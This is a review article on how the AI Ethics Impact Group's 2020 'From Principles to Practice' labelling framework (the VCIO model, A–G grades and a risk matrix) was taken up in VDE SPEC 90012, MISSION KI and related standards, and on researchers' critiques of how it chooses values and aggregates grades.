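# Reception and Critiques of the AI Ethics Impact Group's "From Principles to Practice" Report

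## What the report proposed and what it left open

The AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 report *From Principles to Practice* explains how to measure whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system lives up to ethical values such as transparency and justice. Its central idea is a label, like the European Union's energy efficiency label, that rates a system from A to G on each of six values. Standards bodies have since built on the proposal. Critics have disputed how it determines the ratings, and some doubt that a label can express an ethical judgement at all, though few of them discuss the report by name.

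Two German organisations led the AI Ethics Impact Group (AIEI Group): VDE, an association of electrical engineers that also works on technical standards and product testing, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that was running a project on the ethics of algorithms. Sebastian Hallensleben, who oversaw AI at VDE, headed the work. The report has seventeen authors, including computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists from Kaiserslautern, Darmstadt, Stuttgart, Tübingen and Karlsruhe. The three Tübingen members had been working on it since October 2019, according to a University of Tübingen news item also titled *From principles to practice* (2020), and the report came out on 2 April 2020.

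By then governments, companies and researchers had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, nearly all of which named privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The group complained that a company could agree with every word and still not know what to do, and that a watchdog had no way to check whether the company had done it. Outside evidence from the same month supports the complaint. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), an AlgorithmWatch review of more than 160 guidelines, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Thilo Hagendorff, one of the seventeen signatories, had already compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) and concluded that they mostly do not change what developers decide.

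The group proposed describing a system's ethically relevant features in a standard way and letting other people judge whether they suffice. Andreas Kaminski, a philosopher at the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS and another signatory, explained in HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence* why the group rejected two other remedies. Engineers could build ethical rules into the algorithm itself, but no set of rules would win international agreement for every use. Companies could appoint ethics boards, but these might soon become a formality.

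### From a value to a graded answer

The description is based on the VCIO model, which goes back to the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Its four levels are values, criteria, indicators and observables, and one line of the group's transparency table shows how they connect.

Transparency is the value, a general ethical concern. Nobody can inspect transparency directly, so the group names criteria that spell out what fulfils or violates it, one of which is "disclosure of origin of data sets". A criterion is still too abstract to check. Below it come indicators, in the form of questions, and the first of these is "Is the data's origin documented?" The observables are the possible answers, in order from best to worst:

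- the developer logs all training and operating data comprehensively, with version control;
- an intermediary, such as the data supplier, does the logging and version control;
- nobody logs, controls or documents the data in any way.

An assessor picks the answer that fits. The same criterion has two more questions, about whether people can tell which data the system uses for each purpose and whether data sheets describe the training set. The transparency table has twelve indicators in all.

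The AI Ethics Impact Group denies that the questions follow from the value. People have to argue for each criterion and each indicator, and every such choice is as normative as the choice of the value. In Hubig's example, townspeople who drink from a lake want little phosphate in the water, while the people who fish there want more, because phosphate feeds the food chain. Both sides may value "water quality" and trust the same phosphate reading, and still disagree about which reading is good. People using the VCIO model therefore still have to argue about ethics, but the model makes the argument visible and lets them record the outcome.

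Values can also conflict, as when making a system more transparent reduces privacy. The group concedes that measurement cannot resolve these conflicts, and that a regulator or a user has to rank the values. Drawing on the philosophical tradition, it suggests preferring the solution that keeps more options open for later action and avoiding one that leaves people unable to judge their own decisions, though neither test gives a numerical score.

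The tables cover only half of the label's values. Accountability has fourteen indicators and justice has eighteen, some of them unusual for the time, such as a question about the working conditions of the people who annotate training data. Privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability each get a few paragraphs and no indicators.

### One letter for each value

The AI Ethics Label shows six letter grades side by side, with no overall grade. The group wanted a scale of five to seven levels, enough to tell systems apart but few enough to take in at a glance. VDE (2021) later presented this approach to politicians as a middle course between a yes/no seal, which it considered good at best for "ethics washing", and getting endlessly caught up in individual cases.

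Why these six values? The report refers to a meta-analysis of relevant publications and cites Hagendorff's review. Slides by Hallensleben (2023), in *Operationalising Trust*, set out the reasoning more openly. They reproduce a version of Hagendorff's table with 21 guidelines and a count of how many mention each theme. Privacy, accountability and fairness appear in 17 of them. Transparency, safety and a combined theme of common good, sustainability and well-being appear in 15. Human oversight comes next with 12, and is not on the label. The six values are, in other words, the six most frequent themes, with the last one narrowed to the environment. (The foundation's web summary, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice*, speaks of a meta-analysis of more than 100 guidelines. The published review that the report cites has 22.)

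How often guidelines mention a value is a weak reason for choosing it. Hagendorff, writing about guidelines in general before the report appeared, observed that the themes they mention most are those for which technical fixes exist or are within reach, and that accountability, privacy, justice and safety are among the easiest to express mathematically. A label that adopts the most popular values will tend to favour themes with technical fixes too. The group resisted this in places, for instance by broadening justice to include hidden labour.

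Once the values are set, twelve answers about transparency have to be combined into one letter grade. The group calls this step aggregation and compares two rules for it. Schools take the average, so a D in one mathematics test and a B in another make a C. Water quality ratings use minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. Suppose a system earns A, A and D on three indicators, with A counting as 1 and D as 4. The average is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2, which is a B. Under minimum requirements, in their simplest form, the result is a D.

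The group recommends minimum requirements. It argues that each indicator is a necessary condition for an ethical system, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a developer who tests for bias but leaves it in place has achieved no more than one who never tested.

That example is persuasive, but it does not show that all 44 indicators in the three tables are necessary in the same sense, and the report's own notes are inconsistent on this point. According to one, a model with a long record of use and testing might not need additional testing, so one strength could make up for the lack of another. Two more allow for "compensation" between indicators. VDE's later rating catalogue, VDE SPEC 90012, combined necessary conditions with averaged scores instead of relying on necessary conditions alone.

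### Who decides what is good enough

Whether a system's letter ratings are acceptable depends on where it is used. A C for transparency may be fine in a factory and alarming in a hospital. The group therefore borrowed a second instrument, the risk matrix, which Tobias Krafft, one of the signatories, and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig had developed in a 2019 expert report for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

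The matrix has two axes. The horizontal axis shows how much harm a use of AI could do to people's rights, to large numbers of people or to society as a whole. The group refuses to calculate this as damage times probability, since that would put a likely soaking without an umbrella on the same scale as an unlikely nuclear accident. The vertical axis shows how far people depend on the decision. In the 2019 version, it measured whether someone could get a second assessment from another provider or a human official. The report widened it to cover whether a person stands between the system's output and the action, whether those affected can avoid the system or switch to another, and whether they can challenge the result.

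The same recommendation algorithm can fall almost anywhere on the report's risk chart, depending on its use. It falls in the harmless corner when it picks clothing advertisements, and near the opposite corner when it decides who gets access to medicines or therapies. Five risk classes run diagonally between the two corners.

| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating. The group expects most AI systems to fall here. |
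| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the wider decision process |
| 2 | Disclosure of the input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and quality figures that outsiders can verify |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checking by experts |
| 4 | No AI at all, as with autonomous weapons |

The two instruments divide the work between an assessor and a regulator. The assessor can award the label before anyone uses the system. Software that estimates whether a convict will reoffend gets the same letter grades whether the user is a parole board or a social worker planning support after release. The regulator then assigns each use to a class and sets the minimum grades for that class, for example a B on every value in class 2. Hallensleben calls the acceptable level "a political decision" that each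 jurisdiction takes differently.

The division is not entirely clean, because some accountability indicators concern the organisation that runs the system, such as whether it has assigned responsibilities, has an ombudsperson and deals openly with mistakes. Nobody can answer these questions until the system has an operator, and the answers will differ between operators. The group included them deliberately because it holds that a system's effects depend as much on its surroundings as on its code. It did not explain how a label attached to the product could cover them.

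Placing a use on the matrix also takes judgement, as Krafft and Zweig had acknowledged in the vzbv report. They put China's planned social credit score in the most dangerous corner, but noted that the Chinese government would see large benefits and move it well towards the harmless side. They proposed a workshop where all the important parties agree on the placement and explain it in detail. The 2020 report likewise calls for broad participation in drawing the lines between classes, and leaves the final decision to regulators.

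### What the group left undecided

The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged that its report was a draft. It described its tables as "neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct application in the field", and the Bertelsmann Stiftung added that nobody had yet tested the tools in practice.

The report also set no thresholds for converting answers into letters. The question about data origin has three possible answers and the label has up to seven letters, so somebody must decide whether logging by a supplier earns a B or a D. The group describes two methods. Negotiators can assign a letter to each answer, or they can start from each letter and define what it requires of every indicator. The group expects either method to involve long talks with everyone concerned. Until those talks happen, two honest assessors could agree on every fact about a system and still give it different labels.

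Minimum requirements also have a drawback, which the group acknowledges. A provider whose system is rated B for a value can't improve that rating by raising a single indicator to A. The effect is harsher further down the scale, where one D can cancel out every other improvement. The group suggests adding a plus sign for systems with a certain number of better indicators, but doesn't specify how many. The energy label, on which the group's label is modelled, has a similar weakness, since manufacturers can "optimise" for it, according to an article from the University of Stuttgart on Kaminski's work.

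The report discusses who may award a grade only in its last footnote. As an "initial hypothesis", it suggests that an independent body would have to confirm grades A to D, while manufacturers could declare E to G themselves. This division is sensible, because few companies would falsely claim a low grade. But every grade worth advertising would then need an outside assessor, and the group did not name one or estimate what the assessments would cost.

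### What it asked others to do

The group looked to Europe's standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, where industry, researchers and civil society negotiate technical rules, to finish the work. The organisations' committees were to complete the VCIO descriptions of the values and could also change which values were included and what they were called. According to the report, some standards committees had already received parts of the approach favourably. Hallensleben convened two of the committees it lists, so this is weak evidence of support from outside the group.

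The report's other addressee was the European Commission, which had published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and was collecting comments on it. Hallensleben told HLRS that the group had timed its report for that consultation and had been talking to the Commission's AI staff for months. The group asked the Commission to commit to graded labels, because the Commission's wording also allowed a simple seal of approval. It also asked the Commission to replace its two categories, high risk and not high risk, with four or five classes that apply across all sectors, and to prepare legislation giving the finished framework a legal status like that of the energy label.

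## Who took the report up, and for what

VDE has done more with the report than anyone else. Within two years, VDE and a group of large German companies turned the VCIO model into a full rating catalogue, VDE SPEC 90012, which then became a source for an international specification and a German quality standard. Others have taken the report up mostly in catalogue entries, a short section of an Austrian government guide and a few passages in research papers.

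### The case for a shared description

Supporters argue mainly from the buyer's point of view. Vendors of AI products all promise transparency or fairness, but each picks its own terms and evidence, so buyers can't compare their claims. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, the text of VDE SPEC 90012, expect a common scale to make comparison possible. A buyer could see that one product does better on privacy and another on transparency, or could ask for a minimum grade before looking at any product. Developers could set a target grade at the start of a project.

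Regulators would gain something definite to refer to when they set requirements. HLRS, whose philosophers worked on the report, expected the framework to help regulators separate applications that need close regulation from those that pose little risk. By 2023 Hallensleben was presenting the label mainly as good for business. It would let careful companies stand out, keep competition fair, make it easier to comply with the law and reduce red tape for policymakers. He favoured a standard because he defines standardisation as building consensus among everyone with a stake and then writing it down in concrete terms.

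The argument is sound, provided that different assessors give the same product the same grade and that enough products are graded for buyers to compare them.

### From report to specification

The AI Ethics Impact Group had wanted Europe's standards organisations to finish its tables, but a smaller consortium did so first. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the consortium's specification, VDE SPEC 90012. Hallensleben led the project, and VDE published the specification on 25 April 2022.

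Hauschke and Hildebrandt list seventeen further experts who took part. Ten worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing company TÜV Süd. The others, including Hubig and Hagendorff from the original group, came from universities, research institutes and the think tank iRights.Lab. The list includes neither the Bertelsmann Stiftung nor any consumer organisation. VDE's rules for this type of document do not require all potential stakeholders to take part, and VDE did not publish a draft for comment. The catalogue therefore lacks the broad consensus that the 2020 report called for and that Hallensleben gives as the reason for standardising.

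Much of the specification is work that the report had left undone. Privacy and reliability had no indicators in 2020, and now each has several pages of them. The specification also assigns letter grades to the answers, which leaves two assessors who agree on the facts much less room to disagree about the grade. On the question about the data's origin, an A requires structured datasheets that say who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it afterwards. A product whose datasheets have gaps gets a B, and one with no documentation gets a G.

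The consortium also added a provision for supply chains. A company that makes only one component, such as a data set or a model, can have the relevant indicators graded once, and the manufacturer that builds the component into a product can use those grades without rechecking them.

Other changes altered what the label is about. The specification replaced "ethics" with "trustworthiness" throughout, even in a passage it presents as a direct quotation from the report. The AI Ethics Impact Group had defined a value as a general ethical concern, which the quotation changes to "a general trustworthiness concern". The two words differ in meaning, since people can trust a product to do exactly what its maker promises and still think that nobody should build it. The 2020 report had a risk class for such uses, but the specification does not.

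The value called justice was renamed fairness, but it stayed broad. Its three criteria cover bias during development, working conditions in the supply chain, including those of the people who label data, and ecological sustainability. Sustainability therefore lost its own letter on the label, which went from six letters to five, and a buyer who cares about energy use would have to read the full assessment. Human oversight, which had been left out in 2020, was added as a criterion under accountability.

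The consortium dropped the risk matrix as well. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that the description is independent of the risk a product poses and sets no minimum requirements. Companies, users and public authorities may set their own, and manufacturers must still carry out the risk analysis required by European product law. This keeps to the report's division of labour. Unlike the report, however, the specification offers regulators no instrument for judging risk.

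The matrix was used elsewhere, though that use can't be credited to the report. *Guidelines for the use of AI in the administrative work*, from Denkfabrik BMAS, the policy lab of Germany's labour ministry, tell public authorities to plot an AI system by its potential for harm and by people's dependence on it. In one worked example, a system checks whether benefit applications are complete. Dependence is low if the system only warns applicants while they fill in the form, but much higher if it automatically rejects incomplete applications and applicants cannot easily submit new ones.

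The guidelines break dependence into switchability, human oversight and the chance to correct a decision, which is close to the report's widened version of the axis. However, Denkfabrik BMAS credits the matrix to Krafft and Zweig's 2019 expert report, so the guidelines are evidence of that work's influence, not the 2020 report's.

### From specification to label

A company can use a specification to grade a product, but somebody has to run a labelling scheme for the grade to appear on the product, and such schemes have been slow to arrive.

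In October 2022 VDE agreed to cooperate with Confiance.ai, a French research consortium on trustworthy AI whose members include Airbus, Renault and Thales. According to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), the partners wanted a combined label by 2023. In the same document, Hallensleben predicted that products without the label would not succeed anywhere in the world in the long run.

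Hallensleben's July 2023 slides show how a company would obtain the label. The company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", sign a licence agreement and register the product. It could then grade the product itself or pay an approved certification body to audit it, and the alliance would list successful products in a database. He marked the alliance as "under construction".

In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), the standards arm of the engineering organisation IEEE, was still inviting companies to help develop an AI Trust label. VDE's overview of its AI work in 2026, *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, offers the specification as a free document alongside testing and consulting services, but does not name a product that carries the label.

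VDE regularly mentions Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and TÜV Süd when it presents the specification, and in 2022 it cited the list of participating companies as a sign of industry's great interest in the label. These companies helped write the document, and BASF alone sent four people. But a company has good reasons to help draft a rating scheme it may never use, since customers or regulators could one day base their demands on it. Participation shows that the companies considered the rules worth shaping, but it isn't evidence that they graded their own systems. Some may use the catalogue internally without announcing it, which would be easy because the document is free, so the lack of named products doesn't prove that nobody uses it. It does mean that the product comparison supporters promised has no visible market yet.

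### Later German and European schemes

The specification has had more success as a basis for other schemes. In 2024 IEEE, VDE, the organisation Positive AI and IRT SystemX, the institute that coordinates Confiance.ai, published a Joint Specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. The IEEE Standards Association says the document builds on VDE SPEC 90012, IEEE's own CertifAIEd certification programme and the Positive AI framework. The partners kept grades rather than using a simple pass or fail. They also submitted the document to an IEEE working group, P8000, to become a formal standard.

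MISSION KI, a German federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025, went further and produced a complete assessment procedure. The national academy acatech carried out the project with money from the federal digital ministry. MISSION KI's quality standard of November 2025 is voluntary and aimed mainly at start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. OECD's *MISSION KI*, a catalogue entry on the standard, lists VDE SPEC 90012 as one of the standard's three main sources, alongside a test catalogue from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the German federal IT security office's criteria for AI cloud services. MISSION KI also uses the four VCIO levels by name, so it is the clearest example of a publicly funded scheme drawing on the 2020 report.

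(IEEE gives a slightly different pedigree, in which MISSION KI used the Joint Specification. The OECD entry doesn't mention that document. Both routes lead back to VDE SPEC 90012.)

In an assessment under MISSION KI, the company first describes what its system is for and then works out whether each requirement needs a high, moderate or low level of protection. For software that optimises the distribution of electricity, transparency matters much more than non-discrimination, because operators and authorities must be able to check why power went where it did. Reliability matters for every system. The company then grades its system from A to D on each criterion and compares the grade with the level of protection needed. A high level requires an A. The result applies only to the version assessed, and it lapses if the system's purpose or surroundings change substantially.

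This restores the link between grade and context that VDE SPEC 90012 had left out. The protection analysis serves the same purpose as the risk matrix, although the OECD entry does not trace it to the matrix. The 2020 proposal relied on regulators and independent assessors, but under MISSION KI the company can do the whole assessment itself, against levels set by the standard, and outside validation is optional.

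The schemes also differ in which values they grade and in what the buyer finally sees.

| Scheme | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Impact Group, 2020 | Transparency, accountability, justice, privacy, reliability, environmental sustainability | One letter, A to G, for each value |
| VDE SPEC 90012, 2022 | Transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, reliability | One letter, A to G, for each value |
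| Joint Specification, 2024 | Human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, social and environmental well-being | Grades, as the basis for a future label |
| MISSION KI, 2025 | Reliability, AI-specific cybersecurity, data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight | Pass or fail, worked out from grades A to D |

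Human oversight, originally omitted, has become a value of its own, and accountability is no longer a top-level value in either later scheme. The environment was restored as a value in 2024 and dropped again in 2025. The four-level method has therefore lasted better than the list of values, which the group had invited others to change. The label has fared worse, since VDE once dismissed yes/no seals as good at best for ethics washing, but the most developed scheme to use its model ends in a pass or a fail.

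VDE also helped to make that scheme. VDE's *MISSION KI* lists the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer as partners. VDE now sells support to companies that want an assessment, from a first workshop to documenting the results. It has a commercial as well as a technical interest in the method, so its statements about demand deserve some caution.

### European standards and the AI Act

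In 2022 VDE claimed that the German work was contributing to European AI standards and guiding the harmonised standards for the AI Act, the technical rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the law. Some of the same people were certainly involved in both. By July 2023 Hallensleben was chairing JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that works on those standards, and VDE had a place in the steering group for Germany's own AI standardisation roadmap. In his slides, he presents the 2020 report as a contribution to two committee reports, a CEN-CENELEC roadmap of October 2020 and a report on AI ethics by the electrical standards body IEC of July 2021.

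None of this identifies a harmonised standard, or a clause in one, that adopts the VCIO model. A chairman can bring a document to a committee's attention without the committee adopting any of it. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the people who wrote the document.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt took their definition of an AI system from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the consortium tried to make its catalogue compatible with the proposal. The documented influence therefore runs from the Act to their work, rather than from the report to the Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, as the report had recommended, but Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already recommended a risk-based approach in 2019, and Krafft and Zweig had published their matrix the same year. Because the idea was already widely available, the similarity doesn't show who persuaded the European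 Commission.

### Catalogues and government guides

The OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has entries for the report, VDE's specification and the MISSION KI standard. The report's entry, *An interdisciplinary framework to operationalise AI ethics*, is the group's own first-person summary, in which it states that its labelling approach was unique in the field at the time. The specification's entry, *AI Trust Standard & Label*, describes it as one of the inputs into harmonised standards, without naming any of those standards. The OECD states under all three entries that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools.

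The catalogue also invites users to submit examples of how they have applied a tool, but none of the three entries has one. Submission is voluntary, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody has applied the tools. The entries make the report easier to find, but they are not evidence of use.

Britain's AI Standards Hub also reproduces the AI Ethics Impact Group's abstract without assessing it, and files it as a "research and analysis item".

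An Austrian guide for civil servants comes closer to recommending the VCIO model. *Leitfaden Digitale Verwaltung* (Biegelbauer, Schlarb and colleagues, 2024), published by the ministry responsible for the civil service, gives the model a short section of its own. It also includes the model in a table of recommended instruments, alongside the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, two Dutch tools and the guide's own catalogue of criteria for public administration. This is a considered choice by people outside VDE's circle, though use of the guide is voluntary and the model is one option among several. The table puts the model under impact assessment and risk management. That category fits the 2020 report, which came with a risk matrix, better than VDE SPEC 90012, which expressly leaves risk out.

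### Citations in research

Researchers have mostly treated the report as one of many attempts to put AI principles into practice. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 100 AI principles from 29 countries and 121 attempts to implement them, including laws, checklists, software and training courses. They describe the VCIO model without assessing it. However, they count the lack of effective tools among the main reasons principles go unimplemented, which supports the report's starting point.

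Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, call the VCIO model a valid contribution, though they also have objections to it. They review it alongside Google's guidebook for AI designers and "Ethics as a Service", a proposal by Jessica Morley and colleagues. Under that proposal, an outside provider would supply companies with the infrastructure for ethical work, including an independent ethics board and a jointly written code, and would work through the questions with each company. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted a common measure that anyone could apply. The review shows that the two proposals address the same problem, but not that either group drew on the other.

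In the bibliography of VDE SPEC 90012, Hauschke and Hildebrandt list work on independent audits of AI safety, on fairness checklists and on standard datasheets for data sets. They recommend such datasheets in the first indicator, an idea they borrowed from research on AI documentation.

Ciobanu and Mesnita build directly on the VCIO model in their framework for ethical AI in industry. As Corrêa and colleagues describe it, developers first train a system to deal with the ethical problems of its particular application, then keep adjusting it in response to user feedback. The framework takes its norms from the VCIO model, which developers or consumers can use to define which principles apply. This use goes beyond what the model's makers offered. A developer who adopts the group's tables ready-made skips the debate over criteria and indicators that was meant to justify them.

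## Critics who accept the aim but fault the method

Corrêa and colleagues can't tell where the VCIO model's six values come from, and they worry that the people who use the model set their own requirements. They direct both objections explicitly at the report and VDE SPEC 90012, which they treat as one approach. They criticise other frameworks on similar grounds, noting that Microsoft does not disclose the source of its ethical principles either, and call this a recurring theme in the literature.

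### Where the six values come from

The AI Ethics Impact Group presents its values as basic requirements for preventing harm and serving public welfare. It does not list the publications its meta-analysis covered, say how it weighed them, or name any value it rejected.

Hagendorff, by contrast, describes a method, which began with a search of six databases and search engines for documents no more than five years old. Hagendorff then kept those that set out comprehensive principles for AI, and left out most national and company documents. A theme counted only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline was very short. Five of the 21 guidelines in the early version of the review come from two organisations, the research institute AI Now and IEEE, so their priorities count more than once, but readers can see this problem and correct for it.

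The first objection is therefore partly right. Five of the report's values match themes near the top of Hagendorff's table, but environmental sustainability is harder to trace. The table counts sustainability only as part of a broader theme. Energy and resource use, which the group discusses under its environmental value, falls under a separate theme called hidden costs, which only one of the 21 guidelines mentions. The group must have had some reason other than popularity for giving the environment its own letter, and it may well have been a good one, but the report does not give it.

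This gap weakens the claim that the label covers the basic requirements of ethical AI. It weakens the VCIO model much less, because the model would turn a different set of values into graded answers in the same way.

### Who sets the requirements

The second objection is to what Corrêa and colleagues call the model's "self-imposing character". They argue that without an objective measure of risk, putting principles into practice "may become moot". Their evidence is VDE SPEC 90012, in which Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave minimum requirements to companies, users and government bodies. The objection is fair when applied to that document, since a careful buyer could insist on a B for privacy, but a supplier could just as easily decide that an E is enough.

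This objection is weaker against the report, because the AI Ethics Impact Group expected regulators to set minimum grades using the risk matrix, which Corrêa and colleagues do not discuss. But the group left some room for self-imposed rules. It suggests that organisations use the VCIO model to draw up their own commitments where no regulation or official standard exists, and by its own account none existed yet in 2020. It also lets users settle conflicts between values by their own preferences, even if they ignore the application's risk class. The objection therefore describes fairly well how the report would have worked at the time, though not how the group wanted it to work eventually.

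Corrêa and colleagues propose an alternative called ethical problem-solving. An evaluator fills in surveys about an AI application, a matrix converts the answers into an impact level for each principle, and each level comes with its own practical recommendations. Developers can't simply choose the level they like, but using the framework is voluntary, since Corrêa and colleagues published it for free in the hope that others would adopt it. The impact levels also serve nearly the same purpose as the risk matrix in "From Principles to Practice", because they determine what a developer should do.

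### How VDE SPEC 90012 calculates a grade

A supplier has another kind of freedom under VDE SPEC 90012, which Corrêa and colleagues do not examine. It comes from the way the specification combines grades. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set out the calculation as follows:

1. The assessor picks an answer for each indicator and converts its letter into a number, from 0 for A to 6 for G. If a product contains several data sets or models that would earn different letters, the worst one counts.
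2. The assessor checks for negative anchor indicators, which stand for necessary conditions. If one of them has a G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation for that criterion stops. If it has an F or better, it counts like any other indicator.
3. The assessor checks for positive anchor indicators, which stand for sufficient conditions. An A on one of these gives the whole criterion an A.
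4. Otherwise, the assessor averages the numbers for all the indicators under the criterion, rounds the result and converts it back into a letter. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B.
5. The assessor averages the criteria under each value in the same way, with equal weight. There are no anchors at this level.

(The instruction is to round to "the next integer", which could mean the nearest whole number or always the one above. Every example below comes out the same on either reading.)

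The last step, averaging the criteria, has large effects. Reliability has two criteria, one for the product's design and one for its operation. Suppose the design is excellent, but nobody monitors or tests the product in use and it has no fallback if it fails. The product gets an A for design and a G for operation. These count as 0 and 6, so the average is 3 and the label shows a D.

The failure is harder to see in a value with more criteria. Transparency has four, including intelligibility. A model that nobody knows how to interpret, from a developer who never looked for a simpler one, could get a G for intelligibility. If the developer documents the data and the system thoroughly and gives outsiders full access, the system can get an A on the other three criteria. The average is 6 / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the system gets a C for transparency.

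The minimum-requirements rule would give a different result. The AI Ethics Impact Group never set the rule's thresholds, so the last column of the table assumes that an overall grade from A to F requires better than a G on every criterion.

| Value | Grades of its criteria | Average | VDE SPEC 90012 | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | G, A | 3 | D | G |
| Accountability, privacy or fairness | G, A, A | 2 | C | G |
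| Transparency | G, A, A, A | 1.5 | C | G |

Averaging avoids the weak incentives of minimum requirements, because a supplier who improves one weak answer usually moves closer to a better letter grade. Negative anchor indicators give essential conditions limited protection while letting the other grades average out. The protection does not extend beyond the criterion, and it applies only to a G, so an F on an essential condition is averaged like any other grade. The specification's tables of graded answers also label only one indicator, on how anonymous the data are, as a positive anchor, and none as a negative anchor.

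### What a supplier could do with the average

The design criterion for reliability has eight indicators. One is whether the system copes with changing conditions, and another is whether it is protected against attacks. Two others are much easier to satisfy. A supplier earns an A on one by supplying information on how long security updates will last, however short the period, and an A on the other by having the technical documentation.

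A supplier with a G on all four of these indicators and a B on the other four averages (4 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 3.5, which rounds to 4, an E. If the supplier then writes the technical documentation and puts a note about updates in the box, two of the Gs become As, the average falls to (2 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2, and the criterion rises to a C. If the product has a B for operation, its reliability grade on the label goes from D to C, even though the product is exactly as fragile and as easy to attack as before.

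This example is inferred from the rules rather than taken from a recorded case of gaming, and it assumes that neither serious failure is a negative anchor. Outside audits would not solve the problem, because it does not depend on dishonesty. An auditor would confirm that all eight answers were true and arrive at the same C. A buyer who read the full assessment would notice the two Gs, but the label is meant for people who won't read it.

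### Adding principles to the model

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology propose a revision that addresses part of this problem. They consider the VCIO model highly applicable and easy to understand, and Rafaela Hillerbrand was one of the report's seventeen signatories, so their paper is closer to a sympathetic revision than to an outside critique.

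Martin and colleagues first criticize the title *From Principles to Practice*, because the report names no principles, or at least leaves it unclear what the group means by the word. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a norm for how people should act. They give three reasons for adding principles between values and criteria. First, principles are less abstract than values and guide action, which shortens the step to a concrete criterion. Second, AI ethics guidelines already consist mainly of principles. Third, many of the same principles recur across guidelines, so a model that uses them can start from existing agreement.

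The resulting VPCIO model has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability become principles. Well-being, for instance, includes the principle of enhancing autonomy, which in turn includes the criterion of enhancing human decision-making. One indicator for that criterion is whether the system encourages users to make decisions. To get an A, a system that suggests options must give its operator all the relevant information and make it as easy to choose something else as to accept a suggestion.

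The new values have a clearer origin than the six in the report, because Martin and colleagues derive them from a comparison of named ethics guidelines, international conventions and laws. But they did not base every choice on the comparison alone. They include equity among their principles, though they note that it was not part of the consensus, and they concede that understanding is not a classical ethical value. They also keep much of the lower part of the model. For example, they take the criteria for accountability directly from VDE SPEC 90012.

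Each of the extra levels can further obscure a bad grade, as one of Martin and colleagues' own invented examples shows. In it, a system has incomplete security measures and gets a D on the criterion for robust design. After averaging with better results, the principle above the criterion gets a C, the next principle up gets a B, and the value of well-being also gets a B.

### The robot and the face-swapping app

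Martin and colleagues suggest changing the scoring so that a negative anchor indicator can fail at a grade better than G, such as D, if the use is dangerous enough. They also suggest that in some cases the failure should carry up through the principles to the value instead of being averaged.

The first idea has a precedent in a footnote to the report, where the AI Ethics Impact Group mentions "killer" effects. These occur when an answer crosses a negotiated boundary. VDE SPEC 90012 fixed that boundary at G for every product, and Martin and colleagues want to renegotiate it.

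Martin and colleagues use two case studies to show why. The main one builds on KIARA, a project funded by the German research ministry, and concerns an AI-assisted robot that enters a possible radiation zone before emergency crews to look for hazard symbols and people. They suppose that the robot detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and everyone else with a probability of 95%. If there were 100 people from each group in the zone, it would miss about 50 people of colour and 5 others. The criterion for fairness in development fails, and they argue that, because lives may depend on detection, the principle of non-discrimination and the value of justice should fail too.

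The second case is a face-swapping app that fails the same fairness criterion because it produces worse results when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. If that failure carried up through the rating, it could lead to a recommendation not to buy the app, or even to a ban. Martin and colleagues think one could reasonably include the failure in an average here, because people use the app for private entertainment, as long as the low grade for non-discrimination remains visible. They add that swapping faces without consent could still do serious harm.

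Both cases are thought experiments, as Martin and colleagues say in a footnote, and the detection rates are invented. Nobody measured a robot's performance or asked several assessors to grade the same system. The cases make a good argument that one scoring rule can be too lenient for one use and too strict for another, but they provide no evidence that assessors would agree on when a failure should carry upwards.

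Martin and colleagues also misplace the fault slightly by attributing the averaging of failed criteria to both the report and VDE SPEC 90012. The report recommended minimum requirements, under which a serious failure already lowers the grade of the whole value. Their proposal for the robot is in effect a return to the report's 2020 rule for dangerous uses.

### Whether grades would still be comparable

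Martin and colleagues conclude that the anchors and minimum scores need reconsidering for each AI system and each intended use. The label would then apply to the use that the assessor tested, whereas the AI Ethics Impact Group had wanted a product's grades to stay the same for every use.

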